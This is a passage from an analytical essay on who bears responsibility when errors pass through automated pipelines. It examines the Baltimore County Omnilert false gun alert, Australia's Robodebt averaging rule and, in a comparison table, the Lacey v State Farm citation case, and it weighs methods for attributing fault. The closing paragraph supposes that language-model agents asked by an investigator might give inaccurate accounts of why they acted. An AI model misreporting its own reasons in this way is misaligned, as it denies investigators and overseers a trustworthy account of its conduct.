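Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why she reported it anyway. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. She noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and speaking to the police. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message.

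A correction does little good if the wrong output stays in circulation and looks the same as before. The same problem would arise in the benefit case if step 4 corrected the income to 2,400 but left the original refusal in the queue for letters. The alert system could have marked the alert itself as cancelled, so that anyone who opened the link saw the cancellation first. The Inspector General recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

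The principal's call was not part of the official procedure. The school system says that its safety department calls the police if it validates an alert, and that other staff receive notifications only "for awareness". Under that procedure, she had nothing to do, whether the alert was live or cancelled. But someone who sends a principal a picture of a possible gunman outside her school should expect her to act on it, so the designers had in effect created a handoff without planning for it.

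The police could also have stopped the response. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the county police, and a police representative had helped cancel it. The department therefore had the information it needed when its precinct sent officers, but the officers seem not to have known about the cancellation. They apparently did know that the report came from software, since WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes them rushing to the scene with guns drawn after receiving an Omnilert alert. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the Inspector General's finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

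The cancellation mattered more because an unreviewed alert was very weak evidence of a gun. Matthews reports that the monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the schools required a call to the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one flag in 2,500 required a call. (Newsweek produced Matthews's article with an AI assistant. The Baltimore Banner separately reports the figure of fewer than 1%, but not the 96%.) A lawsuit claims that the software put the probability of a gun that evening at 90%. Unless that score was far higher than usual, it greatly overstated the probability.

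Accounts still differ on what the detector got wrong. A company spokesperson said the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The Inspector General attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen saw the image and told The Baltimore Banner that "it looked like a bag of chips". Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge for themselves.

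The record of the times is clear, and the police released body-camera footage while defending their response, according to WMAR. But the Inspector General could not confirm that administrators had received training before the system went live, because nobody supplied attendance logs. It is harder to criticise the principal for ignoring a procedure if no one can show that she had learned it.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects racial bias. The Inspector General found none in the software, which detects only objects and does not use race. But software that does not use race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, and inspecting the software cannot answer that because the principal's decision was a later step.

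School officials and Omnilert said that the technology had worked as intended. This is a reasonable defence of the detector alone, because its designers expected false alarms and provided for human review. A stricter threshold would also risk missing real guns. Omnilert faces a lawsuit over a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025, where its system allegedly failed to detect the gun. But the defence does not cover how the county connected the detector to principals and police.

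The school system accepted the Inspector General's recommendations and retrained its administrators. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) reports that four students then sued in Baltimore County Circuit Court in November 2026. Matthews lists Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers as defendants. The students want damages and an order barring the use of Omnilert until the schools have adequate checks and training. Their claims are still allegations.

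The principal shares responsibility under the questions for judging a later step. The cancellation was a clear warning sign, and she passed on the alert as if it were live. But she had tried to reach the people who could have corrected her, and the design of the messages made her mistake likely. I think more of the responsibility lies with those who chose to send her alerts and did not make cancellations impossible to miss.

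### Averaging in the Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme could calculate debts wrongly even when it read its data correctly. Between 2015 and 2019, the government department that paid welfare benefits compared the earnings people had reported with yearly totals from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person did not supply better evidence, the department could divide the yearly total evenly across 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result. But benefits depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

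Suppose someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives a benefit of 500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by half of any earnings above 200 a fortnight. This person earns nothing while on the benefit, so every payment is correct. But averaging the year's earnings of 26,000 gives 1,000 a fortnight. The department would then conclude that it had overpaid 400 in each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit, and demand 5,200 that the person did not owe.

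The arithmetic in this calculation is right, and every number except the average is a fact. An investigator who checked one decision against the rule would find no mistake in the decision. The error was in the rule, which gave the right answer for people with steady incomes but could give a wrong one for anyone whose income varied.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced the rule's history in its *Report* (2023). Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal to Cabinet did not explain the averaging and indicated that the scheme needed no new legislation. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies.

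Later warnings were at least as clear. From 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that the department could not base a debt on averaging alone. The department did not appeal, and it kept using the rule for everyone else. In 2018, an outside law firm prepared advice that the method was unlawful, but officials left it as a draft. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case.

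The tribunal corrected the cases that came before it, but this did not help people who never appealed. A department that counted only the wrong decisions corrected on appeal could have thought its safeguards were working. The scheme also made recipients the main check on the rule. They were the people most likely to notice a false debt, but they often had the least ability to disprove it. Staff had previously been able to ask employers for payslips. Now people on low incomes had to find the records themselves, and these were sometimes years old.

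In 2021, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected and paid A$112 million in a settlement. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission to reopen the case.

Holding individuals responsible took longer. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those who had already left could not be penalised under the code. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them. The anti-corruption commission's inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest, and an independent reviewer then reconsidered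 the decision. In February 2025, the commission announced that it would investigate all six.

### What the cases do to the rules of responsibility

| | *Lacey v State Farm* | Baltimore County | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error entered | An outline made partly with AI tools | The detector's alert | The averaging rule |
| Who carried it | Lawyers at both firms | The principal, the resource officer and the precinct | Every decision that relied on averaging |
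| Who could have stopped it | Anyone who looked up the citations | Reviewers did; the principal or the police could have kept it stopped | Officials who knew of the legal warnings |
| Main record | Outline, drafts, emails, sworn statements | Alert times, body-camera footage, Inspector General's interviews | Legal advice, Cabinet papers, testimony |
| Who answered for it | Both firms, jointly | The schools retrained staff; a lawsuit followed | The government paid; 12 officials had breached the code |
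| Origin rule | Strained, since relying on the origin was no excuse | Badly strained, since reviewers had repaired the error | Supported, if the origin includes the rule's design |
| Judging each later step by what it knew and had to do | Supported | Supported, with allowance for poor design | Supported, especially after each new warning |

In the Baltimore County case, the automated methods for finding a faulty step would give different answers. The definition that Zhang and colleagues use would select the detector, because without its alert nobody would have called the police. The definition that Chen and colleagues use would select the point after which nobody could stop the response, which probably came after the principal's call. CHIEF, the method from Wang and colleagues, clears an earlier step if a later one corrected its error. It fits this case best, because it would lead an investigator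 to ask how a corrected error came back.

Robodebt is harder for all of these methods. They look for the step in a single run that departed from what it should have done, but in each Robodebt run the software did what its designers intended. An attribution tool would need to be given the law as well as the rule to detect a problem. The origin rule works better here than in the other two cases, because changing the averaging rule would have prevented all the false debts. But it leaves out the officials who kept the scheme running after learning that it might be unlawful. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame depends on what people thought possible before they acted, so it would give those officials a higher score with each warning, even though the rule never changed.

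Lacey's lawyers, the school principal and the Australian officials were all warned while they could still prevent harm. The lawyers had Wilner's email, the principal had a text message, and the officials had a series of legal opinions and rulings. These cases became public because someone investigated them thoroughly, and an ignored warning is the kind of fact that prompts an investigation. They therefore don't show that most pipeline failures include an ignored warning.

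None of these errors passed from one language-model agent to another. People passed on the false citations and the cancelled alert, and fixed rules passed on the false debts. This made the investigators' work easier, because they could ask people to explain what the documents did not show. Wilner learned from Copeland's sworn statement why the outline contained cases that did not exist, and the Inspector General learned from the principal why she had missed the cancellation. If language-model agents had filled those roles, an investigator could have asked them too, but their answers might not have accurately described why they acted as they did.
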